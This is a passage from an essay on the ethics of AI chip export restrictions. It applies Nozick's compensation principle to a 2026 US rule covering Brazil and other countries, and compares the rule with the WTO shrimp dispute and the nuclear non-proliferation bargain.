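2. Other people may forbid him to drive in order to protect themselves.
3. He might have driven all his life without hurting anyone, and nobody can tell in advance.
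4. In a society that depends on cars, the ban puts him at a serious disadvantage, and he has to spend money on taxis or a chauffeur.
5. So the people who forbid him to drive for their own safety must compensate him for that disadvantage.

Nozick doesn't apply the principle to every prohibition. If someone wants to play Russian roulette with your head, you may stop him without paying him. A factory's neighbours also owe its owner nothing if they stop him from using an unusually dangerous process. At first Nozick separates these cases from those that call for compensation by asking whether the activity is a normal part of most people's lives. But the answer depends on how one describes the activity, since Russian roulette is also a way of having fun and the dangerous process is a way of earning a living.

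Nozick therefore counts a person as disadvantaged by a ban if it leaves them badly placed compared with the normal situation, not merely worse off than they would have been without it. A manufacturer who loses his most profitable option but has other good ones is not disadvantaged in this sense. Suppose the ban costs the driver $3,000 a year in taxi fares and also ends his plans for a lucrative racing career. Nozick's principle would require compensation for the fares but probably not for the lost career, since most people manage without a racing career.

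Nozick argues that people's right to forbid the driving may be conditional on their paying compensation. He is replying to the objection that if they have a right to forbid it, they need not pay, and if they don't, they should stop forbidding it.

Nozick thinks the driver may claim compensation only for the disadvantage of not driving, rather than negotiate a price based on what frightened neighbours would pay. His reason is a difference between two kinds of deal. Buying bread leaves you better off than if the baker had nothing to do with you, but paying someone not to endanger you only gives you back the safety you would have had without him. Nozick calls a deal of the second kind unproductive if, in addition, the seller would not have bothered with the activity except to sell you relief from it, as when a neighbour plans an ugly building only so that you will pay him to drop it. That neighbour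 has no claim to compensation because he loses nothing by giving up something he never wanted to do, whereas the driver does lose something.

The duty to compensate also discourages needless bans. If the added safety is worth less to the public than the ban costs the people under it, the public will be unable or unwilling to pay compensation, and there will be no ban. Nozick even suggests that a society that locks up people who have committed no crime, because they seem likely to commit one, might have to compensate them by housing them in something like a guarded resort.

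### Criticisms of the principle

The main weakness of Nozick's principle is that he never defines disadvantage. He admits that he is "not completely comfortable" relying on a principle whose details he hasn't worked out. The normal situation is easy to picture for drivers in a rich country in the 1970s but much harder for AI, which changes every few months and which countries use to very different degrees. A government could also avoid owing compensation by banning everyone from driving, since nobody would then be at a disadvantage compared with anyone else.

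Some critics ask why the driver should get less than his full loss. Nozick considers whether his principle is a compromise between paying nothing, because the driver is dangerous, and paying everything, because he may never hurt anyone. He says it reflects the combined weight of both considerations rather than simply splitting the difference. This describes the principle more than it justifies it, because the two considerations could just as well support paying three quarters of the loss.

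Nozick uses the principle to show how a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights, if it stops people from enforcing justice privately but protects them in return. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard raised a different objection in 1977, that a committed anarchist might lose something no payment could replace. A government that cares more about technological independence than about money could say the same about a chip restriction.

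The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* lists the underpinning, "if any", of the rights Nozick asserts among the topics that most deserve discussion. But his principle of compensation does not depend on the rest of his libertarianism. Someone who supports high taxes and a large welfare state can still think it unfair for a group to make itself safer by imposing losses on others.

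### Countries that are building something dangerous

Suppose a target country is training a system that could well escape its developers' control and kill many people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) envisages that states could escalate to disrupting such a project, as they have intervened against violations of arms-control agreements. Nobody would owe the country anything for the lost project, because its government would be imposing the kind of risk that Nozick illustrates with playing Russian roulette on other people.

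A restricting state may owe something to an excluded country's citizens even when it owes their government nothing. Feinberg discusses one of Thomson's examples, in which an attacker ties a child to the front of his tank. The defender has nowhere to hide and destroys the tank, killing both. Feinberg thinks the defender owes the attacker nothing, but has a strong obligation to the child's parents. Likewise, if a ban meant for a weapons laboratory also stops a children's hospital from getting chips, the restricting state may owe the hospital something. A narrower ban would reduce what it owes. The proposed agreement tries to limit its research restrictions in this way by exempting safe, specialised AI.

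The case is harder if the restricting state is training equally dangerous systems itself. Nozick's driver has to stop because he is more dangerous than other drivers, and the United States could not justify a ban on Chinese projects that way if its own projects were just as risky. China would still have no claim to compensation for giving up a project that endangers everyone, but it could fairly demand that the United States stop too.

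### Countries that only might

Other target countries have engineers and money but no dangerous project, and resemble the driver with epilepsy. Nozick might even doubt that anyone may restrict them. He thinks a state may strike first at a country that is about to attack, or that has announced it will attack once it is ready. The state may not strike a country merely for getting stronger, because any harm would require a further wrong decision that the country has not made. Buying chips is similarly harmless unless somebody later decides to do something dangerous with them.

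This argument is weaker against chip restrictions than against war. Refusing to allow a sale is much milder than bombing a factory. A developer can also lose control of a system without deciding to harm anyone, so waiting for a decision to do harm may mean acting too late. Restricting a country that only might become dangerous can therefore be justified, but the country has a good claim to compensation for the losses the restriction causes in ordinary life.

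An excluded country's claim to compensation would cover computing power for hospitals, universities and companies if the restriction leaves them with much less than is normal elsewhere. It would probably not cover the chance to train a frontier model, because very few countries train one. A government that has publicly announced a dangerous programme has a weaker claim, which it could strengthen by dropping the programme and letting inspectors confirm this.

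### Bystanders

A bystander has the strongest claim, because its position is much like that of the cabin's owner. Brazil is a little like the driver, since selling it chips carries some risk that smugglers will get hold of them. But that danger comes from the smugglers and their customers, whereas the driver would cause the crash himself. Nozick's limit to disadvantage makes some sense for people whose own activity is dangerous, but it is hard to see why a Brazilian university should have to accept it.

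Bystanders that contributed to the risk should get less compensation. A government that ignored chip smuggling, for example, is partly to blame for the restriction. A data-centre company that made its money by renting chips to restricted customers resembles the factory owner with the dangerous process, so it has little claim to compensation for losing that income. It may still have a claim for chips it can no longer use to serve other customers.

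The United States may also want a bystander country such as Brazil to inspect data centres and catch smugglers. This is a useful service, like selling bread, so Nozick's reasons for limiting payment don't apply to it. Brazil could charge whatever it can negotiate for this work, on top of compensation for its losses.

### How much is owed in one case

In an invented example, AI investment would bring a bystander country $2.0 billion a year. The restriction cuts this to $1.2 billion, but the added safety is worth $0.3 billion a year to the country. Unrestricted countries of similar size and income gain $1.6 billion a year on average.

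| What the payment covers | Calculation (billions) | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss | $2.0 − $1.2 | $0.8 billion |
| Loss net of safety | $0.8 − $0.3 | $0.5 billion |
| Disadvantage against similar countries | $1.6 − $1.2 | $0.4 billion |

The disadvantage is only half the full loss because the country was doing unusually well. Without the restriction, it would have gained $0.4 billion more than similar countries, and Nozick's principle does not require compensation for losing that extra gain. The value of safety does not affect this calculation, because similar countries get the same protection without being restricted.

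The payment depends heavily on how much similar countries gained. If they had gained only $1.1 billion, the country would be at no disadvantage and would get nothing. If they had gained $2.4 billion, the gap would be $1.2 billion, but the payment should be capped at the $0.8 billion the restriction caused. If the restriction had also covered the similar countries and reduced their gains to $1.2 billion, the disadvantage would disappear even though the country had lost just as much. The comparison should therefore use only unrestricted countries.

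The fairest compensation for an innocent bystander is probably between $0.5 billion and $0.8 billion, because deducting part of the value of the safety it gains seems fairer than deducting all or none of it. For a country that might itself become dangerous, $0.4 billion is easier to defend.

### Dividing the bill among three payers

Suppose the possible payers are the restricting state, a rich ally with few AI laboratories, and the target country, which has many laboratories but is less wealthy. They hold 70, 5 and 25 per cent of the three countries' frontier computing power, respectively. In the same order, their yearly gains from AI and from its control are $50 billion, $30 billion and $20 billion, and their national incomes above what their people need for a basic standard of living are $8 trillion, $9 trillion and $3 trillion. The calculations based on these three measures all support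 a payment of at least $400 million a year.

| Payer | By contribution | By benefit | By ability to pay | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting state | $280 million | $200 million | $160 million | $213 million |
| Rich ally | $20 million | $120 million | $180 million | $107 million |
| Target country | $100 million | $80 million | $60 million | $80 million |

The ally would pay nine times as much under ability to pay as under contribution, so it would insist that those who created the risk should pay. The restricting state and the target would each pay less under ability to pay than under any other principle, so they could take the same side in the negotiations despite their rivalry. The restricting state's bill varies proportionally less between principles, and it owes at least 40 per cent under all of them.

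Nozick would probably divide the cost of compensation according to how much each payer benefits. On aircraft noise, he says it seems fairest for airports, airlines and ultimately passengers to compensate the people who live near the runway. If the flights are worth more than the damage they do, passengers can pay for the damage and still benefit. In the example, the three payers together gain $100 billion a year, so they would hardly notice paying $400 million.

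He makes an exception for people too poor to compensate those they restrain. The restrainers need only pay until both groups are about equally badly off. This exception might excuse a group of poor countries that restricted a neighbour, but it cannot excuse the United States.

### If nobody can measure the loss

Nobody can observe the $2.0 billion that the bystander would have gained without the restriction. The bystander's government has a reason to exaggerate it, and Washington has a reason to understate it.

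A rough figure can be enough to act on. If the true figure is between $1.6 billion and $2.4 billion, the full loss is between $0.4 billion and $1.2 billion. The payers could pay $0.4 billion now and argue about the rest later. Paying nothing would mean estimating the loss at zero, which everyone would know was wrong in this case.

Disadvantage is the more practical measure here because economists can observe what similar countries actually gain. The November 2026 rule may also produce useful data. Suppliers must report their exempt sales, so Washington will know how many chips US-owned companies received while local ones waited for licences. The bureau is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review, so local companies can put their losses on record.

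Fixed amounts can avoid many of the remaining arguments. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, a United Nations commission paid a set sum, starting at $2,500 each, to people who had been forced to flee, without making them prove exactly what they had lost. A compensation scheme for chips could likewise pay a set amount for each month a licence is late. It would do little for a country that claims to have lost decades of growth, but such claims are probably too speculative to pay in full.

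### If payment encourages threats

A government with no interest in frontier AI might announce a huge training programme in the hope that someone will pay it $500 million to stop. If someone does, other governments will make similar announcements.

Something similar happened in climate policy. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a byproduct of making a common refrigerant. The credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas. Some factories seem to have made more refrigerant to have more of the gas to destroy, and the European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

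Nozick's discussion of blackmail suggests a good rule for compensation. He thinks an author who has discovered someone's secret may charge for leaving it out of a book, but only as much as the author loses in royalties. The payment the author could extract doesn't count as part of that loss. Similarly, a government should get only what it would lose by stopping if nobody were ever paid to stop. A government that fakes a programme to get paid would lose nothing, since it never wanted to build anything. To tell real programmes from fake ones, a fund could look for budgets, contracts and staff that existed before the restriction became likely.

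States may still decide to give benefits to a country that makes threats. In a fictional scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), China threatens war unless the United States slows its AI development. The resulting agreement mainly restrains the United States, and China might also receive older American models or a share of the gains from American growth. Giving China these benefits could be sensible if it avoids a nuclear war, but they would not be compensation, because China is not the country giving up its AI project.

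Compensating bystanders creates less of an incentive problem, because a country gains nothing from getting itself restricted if the payment only covers its loss. A government might do less to stop smuggling if it expected compensation for the consequences, but the scheme could then reduce its payment.

### If regulators don't normally pay

When a government bans lead in paint, it doesn't compensate the paint companies. The US government doesn't pay Nvidia for the sales it loses under the chip rule either. Governments could hardly function if they had to pay for every loss a new regulation causes.

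But the paint companies were selling the dangerous product, which makes them more like the factory owner than like Brazil. Their government also restricts everyone else, so a paint company that loses money from one rule gains from others that keep its water clean and stop its competitors from cheating. Its owners can vote against the politicians responsible for the rule. Brazilians gain something from US controls on other countries, but they can't vote in US elections.

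Governments sometimes pay innocent people who lose out because of a safety measure. During the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, British authorities slaughtered more than 6 million farm animals, including healthy ones on farms near an outbreak, and paid the farmers over £1 billion. Such payments give farmers a reason to report sick animals instead of hiding them, and compensation could similarly make a bystander government more willing to report smuggling. But most of the hotels and other rural businesses that lost visitors because of the epidemic got nothing. A Brazilian company waiting for chips is more like those hotels than the farmers, so this precedent supports only part of its claim.

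Having to pay compensation also gives governments a reason to restrict carefully. National Law Review notes that the new rule includes a way to add more countries to the list. If Washington had to pay for each addition, the bureau would have a stronger reason to ask whether it was necessary.

Small losses can go uncompensated. If a company gets its licence after two weeks, processing a claim might cost more than the delay did. A threshold would exclude such claims, as long as the bureau could not stay below it by splitting one long delay into several short ones.

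### If the money stops at the government

A payment to Brazil's treasury might never reach the university that waited for its chips. The government could spend the money on something else, or give it to companies with better political connections.

The government may be owed part of the money because it loses tax revenue when data centres go elsewhere. The rest should go to the people and institutions harmed by the restriction, and the payers could make this a condition of payment. The commission that handled claims against Iraq sent most of its payments through governments, but it required them to report how they distributed the money and to return whatever they had not paid out. Such rules make corruption easier to detect, though they will not stop all of it.

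Paying the government is least defensible when the restriction targets a dangerous country, since the money might help fund the project the restriction is meant to stop. It would then be better to help the country's hospitals directly, for instance by letting them use a medical model that runs on computers abroad.

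## Equal treatment among the countries restricted

Payment is a poor remedy for a restriction that should not have applied. If Brazil does not belong on the November 2026 list, Washington should remove it rather than compensate it. Before anyone calculates compensation, a restricting state should therefore be able to explain why it chose these countries and why a milder measure would not have worked.

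A restriction has to treat similar countries alike, but it also has to be necessary. Washington could end Brazil's unequal treatment by adding Mexico and Chile to the list, but Brazil would gain very little and two more countries would have to apply for licences.

### Diversion, enforcement and alliance

A state that wants to keep chips away from dangerous users can decide which countries to restrict based on the risk of diversion, the quality of their export enforcement, or whether they are allies.

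Diversion risk has the closest connection to safety. Suppose one country imports 100,000 advanced chips a year and smugglers get 10 per cent of them, while another imports 5,000 and smugglers get 1 per cent. Smugglers would then get 10,000 chips a year from the first country and 50 from the second. A state that restricted only the second could hardly claim that diversion was its reason. But even in the first country the risk comes from particular buyers, and a public hospital there may be as safe a customer as one in Ohio.

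Smuggling is harder where customs officers inspect shipments and prosecutors bring cases, so enforcement is a fair criterion if the restricting state measures it the same way everywhere. But inspections cost money, so a poor country can do badly without tolerating any smuggling, and it may need training more than a restriction. The November 2026 rule also considers how far a country coordinates with the Bureau of Industry and Security on enforcement. That is reasonable up to a point, but a country can run strict controls of its own and still disagree with Washington about other things.

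Safety is a weak reason to base restrictions on whether a country is a US ally. An ally may reduce the risk by sharing intelligence and arresting smugglers when Washington asks, but a neutral country could do the same. If the fear is that AI will help someone make a biological weapon, a careless laboratory in an allied country is as dangerous as one anywhere else. Alliances matter more if the aim is to keep military technology among friendly countries.

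### Why Germany and not Poland

The AI Diffusion Rule put ten EU members in its top tier and the other 17, including Poland and Portugal, in the middle tier. None of the three criteria explains this split very well.

Portugal was a founding member of NATO, and Poland hosts thousands of American troops. Ireland belongs to no military alliance, yet it was in the top tier. An older list in the US export rules makes it easier for trusted countries to buy some sensitive goods, and it includes Poland and Portugal alongside Germany and France.

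Differences in enforcement may partly explain the split. All EU members control the same list of sensitive goods, but each issues its own licences and does its own policing, and some surely do it better than others. The bureau does not seem to have published a comparison. Even if Poland had been a serious smuggling risk, someone could have bought the chips in Munich and driven them to Warsaw without passing a routine customs check, so the split would have given little protection.

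The bureau's other test is whether a country's companies would use AI in ways that serve US and allied security. This may explain the list better, but it favours countries that already have a strong technology industry. A short list is defensible as a starting point if the excluded countries know what they must do to join.

Identical limits could also have produced unequal results within the middle tier. The limits allowed American cloud companies to place at most 25 per cent of their computing power in the whole tier and 7 per cent in any one country. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) predicted that each company would therefore concentrate on about three countries and choose large markets such as India and Brazil. Portugal, with about 10 million people, could easily have lost out.

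The Trump administration cited damage to US diplomatic relations as one reason for dropping the rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). The administration produced a new list eighteen months later.

### Why Brazil

The summary of the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), gives the same reason for all five countries, "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The BIS press release does not name the five, but it says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. BIS, which has to decide on Brazil's licences, may therefore not have chosen to include Brazil.

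The public evidence is fairly strong for Singapore and Malaysia, where investigators are looking into Megaspeed, and much weaker for Brazil. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) complained that the rule "never explains why" Brazil is on a list with four South-east Asian hubs. That is slightly unfair, since the US government cited Brazil's fast-growing data-centre industry and Huawei's cloud business there. But Huawei also sells cloud services from data centres in Mexico and Chile, where the industry is growing too, and neither country is on the list.

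According to The Brazilian Report, the most likely explanation is a project at the port of Pecém, in the north-eastern state of Ceará. Exame links the data-centre complex there to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, and reports that the complex's first phase is still under construction.

Listing all of Brazil is a clumsy response if the worry is Pecém. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), companies with headquarters in China already needed a licence to buy these chips anywhere in the world. The new limits on remote computing power also apply in every country, listed or not. Listing Brazil adds some protection against a buyer who lies about its customers, because an American official looks at the order before the chips leave. But every Brazilian bank and university that wants the chips must also apply for a licence.

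In Tribuna do Paraná's *EUA impõem restrições à venda de chips avançados para o Brasil*, Igor Lucena, an economist at the Getulio Vargas Foundation, suspects that the measure stems from American displeasure with Brazil's regulation of big technology companies and with the Lula government's criticism of Washington. This is speculation, but a fuller official explanation would make it easier to dismiss. Antonelli (2026), in *Entre Washington e Pequim*, takes the security reason seriously but objects that Washington shows distrust by treating Brazil like countries known for diverting chips.

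Washington's treatment of the United Arab Emirates makes its treatment of Brazil harder to justify. Under changes the bureau made in July 2026, most chip shipments to the Emirates need a licence, but the bureau presumes it will approve them. Sales that involve only buyers on a pre-approved list need no licence. The bureau reviews Brazilian applications case by case, without that presumption. The Emirates are a major trading hub, so they are not an obviously safer destination than Brazil. Washington may have received good security guarantees in return, in which case it could offer Brazil the same terms for the same guarantees.

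### How Malaysia and Brazil have responded

Malaysia has mostly cooperated. Malaysiakini reported on 18 November that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, would notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements (*Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). Alhadjri and Zain describe a Malaysian inquiry into past chip shipments, with help from customs and enforcement agencies (*Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

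On 25 November Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" and played down the cost, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The bank CIMB expects Malaysia to lose more than any other country in South-east Asia. In its worst case, data centres are disrupted for six months, developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction, and economic growth in 2027 is 0.19 percentage points lower.

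A week later Johari asked Washington for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told Parliament, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reported. His admission supports American doubts about Malaysian enforcement, but Washington should give Malaysian customs officers the importers' names if it wants them to catch smugglers. This would be easy, since Nvidia knows a good deal about who buys its chips and Washington can require sellers to report more.

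Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* reports that the US restrictions on chip sales had caused little concern among Brazilian ministers, and that the government was considering a challenge or negotiations but had not decided. Officials were also aware that control over the supply of these chips gives the United States great influence. ABES, the software trade body, wants the government to negotiate and offer cooperation on export controls. Ministers may be unconcerned because they expect the cost to be small, but that would not show that Brazil should bear it.

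### The exemption for American buyers

The data centre exemption covers only companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, so it excludes a German-owned data centre in São Paulo as well as a Brazilian-owned one. According to National Law Review (2026), sellers must report exempt sales monthly, identifying the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, the product, its computing power, the quantity and the date.

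The US government can argue that American companies are easier to monitor. It can demand their records, fine the parent company, and prosecute executives who live in the United States. The exemption also helps Brazilians who rent computing power from American cloud companies. Abolishing it would treat everyone equally, but everyone would then have to wait.

But easier monitoring does not justify limiting the exemption to American buyers. The seller writes the reports, so Nvidia or Dell could report a sale to a Brazilian bank in the same way. Washington has no easy way to punish the bank if the chips disappear, but it could ask the bank to accept inspections and put down a deposit that it would lose if it broke the rules. The Brazilian government could also promise to prosecute offenders.

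Companies based in the United States do not always follow the rules, either. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced that a Texas company had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

The amount Washington saves also matters. The Malaysian company in the earlier example paid $4 million in interest during its six-month wait. If checking a foreign buyer thoroughly would cost the bureau only $50,000, the bureau should hire more staff to do it. The buyer would probably be glad to pay the $50,000 itself if the bureau has no budget for them.

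It would be fairer to exempt any company that passes the same checks, wherever it is based. The Emirati list suggests that the bureau can approve foreign buyers in advance. The present exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors that is not needed for safety, so Brazilians can reasonably suspect the advantage was part of the exemption's purpose.

### The shrimp dispute

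Trade judges have already considered a unilateral American measure that had a good purpose but treated other countries unequally. Under a 1989 law, the United States banned shrimp from countries whose fishing methods endangered sea turtles. To keep selling, most countries with turtles in their waters had to make their fleets use turtle excluder devices, grids that let turtles escape nets. India, Pakistan, Malaysia and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the last two are now also on the chip list.

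The WTO's Appellate Body, its court of appeal, decided the case, known as US–Shrimp, in October 1998. It accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate aim and that the ban served it. But WTO rules forbid applying such measures with "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail", and the Appellate Body found that the United States had broken this rule in several ways.

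| What the Appellate Body objected to | The November 2026 chip rule |
|---|---|
| Washington negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but did not negotiate seriously with the four complainants | Washington negotiated with the Emirates, while Malaysia was still asking for clarification after the new rule came out |
| Caribbean countries had three years to adapt and the complainants about four months | Licences became compulsory for the five countries three days after the rule went on display |
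| Washington refused shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boats had used the devices | A careful Brazilian buyer needs a licence because of where it is, but it can get one |
| Countries had no formal hearing and received no written reasons if Washington refused them | The rule's summary gives one general reason for all five countries and invites comments afterwards |

The chip rule is strongest in its treatment of individual buyers, because the bureau can approve a safe company in a listed country, and weakest on negotiation.

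The United States kept its ban to protect turtles, but it began to accept other methods that worked equally well, offered technical help, and opened talks with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia complained again and lost in 2001. The Appellate Body held that the United States had to negotiate seriously and in good faith, but did not have to reach an agreement before enforcing the ban. Likewise, a fair chip rule could take effect without Brazil's consent.

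### Why a similar ruling on chips is unlikely

WTO rules have a separate exception for security. A state may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including the supply of armed forces and an "emergency in international relations". Unlike the rule in the shrimp case, this exception does not ban unfair discrimination. The United States would almost certainly rely on it to defend restrictions on chips, and maintains that no trade judge may question its decision.

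WTO panels have not entirely accepted that view. In 2019 a panel decided that it could check whether an emergency really existed, although it then ruled for Russia, which had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. In 2022 other panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed, and the cases stalled because the Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, as Washington has blocked appointments to it. China filed a complaint about American chip controls in December 2022, and no ruling seems to have followed. Brazil could file one too, but even if it won, an American appeal would probably leave it with an unenforceable ruling.

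The security exception exists because governments will not let foreign judges decide what they need for their defence. But a restriction can be unfair even if no court will ever hear the case, just as a diplomat can be to blame for a car accident and still be immune from a lawsuit. Brazil can still ask why the United States restricted it and not Mexico, or why a German company in São Paulo needs a licence that an American one does not.

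Secrecy is a better reason for not answering in public. The US government may have intelligence about particular Brazilian buyers that it cannot publish without alerting them. It could still show the evidence to Brazilian officials in confidence, so that they could dispute it or act against the buyers. If its only evidence is a growing industry and Huawei's presence, it should remove Brazil from the list.

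## Benefit-sharing as a condition of legitimate restriction

Suppose the US government explained why Brazil is on the list, exempted every company that passed the same checks, and compensated the universities that had to wait for chips. Brazilians could still ask why they should help enforce a rule that leaves Americans with the best AI and most of the profit from it. Some people would answer that they need not help unless they get a share of AI's benefits. Benefit-sharing differs from compensation because a country could be due a share even if it had lost nothing measurable.

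### Three different claims

Supporters of benefit-sharing often run together three claims:

- **Compliance:** countries that get a share are more likely to respect the restriction.
- **Justice:** every country is due a share of the gains from AI, whether or not anyone restricts it.
- **Legitimacy:** a state that restricts others without giving them a share has no right to expect them to comply.

The compliance claim is a prediction, and *Bridging the Gap between the North and South* (Qiao-Franco and Javadi, 2024) relies mostly on a similar one. It argues that when developed countries strictly control access to AI with military uses, they raise tensions and undermine cooperation, and that fairer access under a multilateral framework would help. That would be a good reason to share even if nobody were entitled to anything. But a country may also comply because it was bribed, or because it is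 afraid, even if it gets nothing in return.

The justice claim applies to Norway as much as to the United States, although Norway restricts nobody. It would still hold if the United States lifted all its controls.

Washington does not need Brazil's help to stop Nvidia from shipping a chip, but it relies on Brazilian customs officers to look for smuggled servers, on Brazilian companies to tell the truth about their customers, and on the Brazilian government not to help anyone route orders through Paraguay. If the legitimacy claim is right, a Brazilian official who refuses to cooperate does not wrong Washington. Simmons similarly thinks a government can be worth having and still have no right to a particular person's obedience.

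### The argument for requiring a share

The case for the legitimacy claim goes like this:

1. A state that imposes rules on outsiders may expect them to comply only if the rules serve their interests too.
2. A restriction that shuts outsiders out of AI and gives them no share in it does not serve their interests.
3. So the state may expect outsiders to comply only if it gives them a share.

The first premise is fairly plausible. In 2006, the political theorists Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane defended a related test for international bodies such as the World Trade Organization, under which a body's legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would bring people much greater benefits. It would be odd to ask less of a single state that makes rules for foreigners who cannot vote in its elections. Some people would say that sharing the benefits is necessary but does not make up for the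 lack of consent. A neighbour who tidies your house without permission may have served your interests, but he has no right to your help next time.

The second premise is weaker because safety is a benefit too. In the earlier example, the chip rule leaves Brazil $1 billion a year better off overall, even if Brazil gets no share of the gains from AI.

A defender could repair the argument by requiring that a restriction do more than leave outsiders slightly better off. Suppose the rule leaves Brazil $1 billion a year better off and the United States $60 billion, and that an equally safe rule, with faster licences and a medical model for public hospitals, would give Brazil $3 billion at little cost to anyone. Brazil still gains from the actual rule, but the United States has no good explanation for choosing it over the alternative. The revised premise is that outsiders need not accept a restriction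 if the restricting state could easily have given them much more without adding to the danger.

A restricting state must share benefits with the countries it excludes when it can do so safely and at a reasonable cost, which will usually be the case. In an emergency, when there is nothing safe to share and no time to arrange sharing, a restriction may be legitimate without it. The November 2026 rule does badly by this standard because it offers Brazil little beyond the chance to keep renting computing power from American companies.

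### A share without a say

A government that gets free AI for its ministries as its share of the benefits may stop complaining about the restriction, even if local companies are still losing business. The "trusted partners" scheme discussed at the G7 summit in Evian could have had this effect.

This objection is a good reason not to treat a share as enough, but it doesn't show that a share is unnecessary. A prisoner needs both food and a fair trial, and a delay in the trial is no reason to withhold the food. A clinic in Mozambique may reasonably prefer a useful model now to a seat on a committee in ten years. The restricting state can reduce the problem by not making the share conditional on political support and by letting recipients help decide how to spend it.

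### Rules against grave danger

Brazil must not build an AI system that could kill millions of people, or help anyone else build one, even if it gets nothing in return. Similarly, someone who keeps smallpox virus in a home freezer cannot demand a reward for not releasing it. A Brazilian official who knowingly lets chips through to a biological weapons laboratory does wrong even if the United States has never shared any benefits with Brazil.

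This defeats the legitimacy claim in its simplest form. But the official's duty comes from the danger, so it would exist without the American rule and binds American laboratories just as much. The duty also does not settle which precautions other people must accept, and it is hard to see how it could require a university in Recife to wait six months for chips that an American-owned company next door gets at once. The official must help stop the weapons laboratory even if Washington shares no benefits. Washington's right to expect help with the rest of the rule is more doubtful, and sharing the benefits would strengthen it.

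### If the benefits spread the danger

Chips given to a hospital can end up in a weapons programme, and engineers who learn to train medical models can train other kinds. Even aid that is used as intended can free resources for harmful purposes. If the United States supplied computing power to Chinese hospitals, China could use more of its own chips for its army.

Political scientists disagree about how often civilian nuclear technology has led to weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received more civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to get the bomb, partly because such programmes attract scrutiny and are vulnerable to sanctions.

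A country that restricts AI should share benefits that carry little danger with most of the countries it excludes. For example, a model that reads X-rays is of hardly any use to a terrorist, and an excluded country can use it over the internet without holding the weights. Where sharing AI would be too risky, the restricting country could share money instead. A target country with a dangerous project is a harder case, because money can also free resources for the project. It may be right to share very little with that country until the project stops.

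### Promises that the giver can withdraw

The June 2026 ban ended access to two models within hours. A country that accepts free use of American models and lets its own industry shrink gives Washington a new way to pressure it.

Something similar happened in nuclear trade. In the 1970s France had a contract with Pakistan's atomic energy commission for a plant to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. France ended the contract soon after it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, according to Arka Biswas, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. France had a good reason, since Pakistan wanted a bomb. But a buyer that didn't want weapons would also have noticed how easily a supplier could back out of a contract.

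The giver can avoid this problem by choosing benefits it cannot take back, such as downloaded weights, trained staff or money already paid. But it then cannot recall them if the recipient misuses them. A sensible compromise would be to give safe benefits permanently and keep control of dangerous ones, giving notice before withdrawing access so that users such as hospitals have time to find a substitute.

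### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept international inspections. In return, Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. It also commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with consideration for developing countries. Under Article VI, members promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

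Some members received a great deal. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975, built many reactors with foreign technology, which it paid for, and now exports its own. Poorer members mostly got smaller things through the International Atomic Energy Agency, such as radiotherapy equipment, training, and help controlling the tsetse fly. The agency's fund for this work has recently been about €90 million a year, or well under €1 million for each country it helps. Pakistan has also had the agency's help without ever joining the treaty, so membership brings less advantage than Article IV suggests.

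India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty either. In May 1974 it tested a nuclear device using materials it had promised its suppliers to use only for peaceful purposes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), an American think tank. The main suppliers no longer trusted the treaty to stop the spread of weapons on its own, so they formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. IDSA's *The Non-Proliferation Orthodoxies Stalling India's NSG Bid* (2016) reports that seven suppliers founded the group, which issued its first guidelines in 1978. In 1992 the group began to require that a country without recognised nuclear weapons put all its nuclear activities under inspection before it could buy, which cut India off completely.

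Members of the treaty already accepted such inspections. They objected to other limits, especially on uranium enrichment technology and on ordinary industrial goods that also have nuclear uses. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of developing countries, has always regarded the suppliers' group as an illegitimate cartel with no mandate from the treaty, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2011). In the bloc's view, its members gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for technology, and the suppliers then made that technology harder to get. Arms Control Wonk also describes the treaty as such a bargain.

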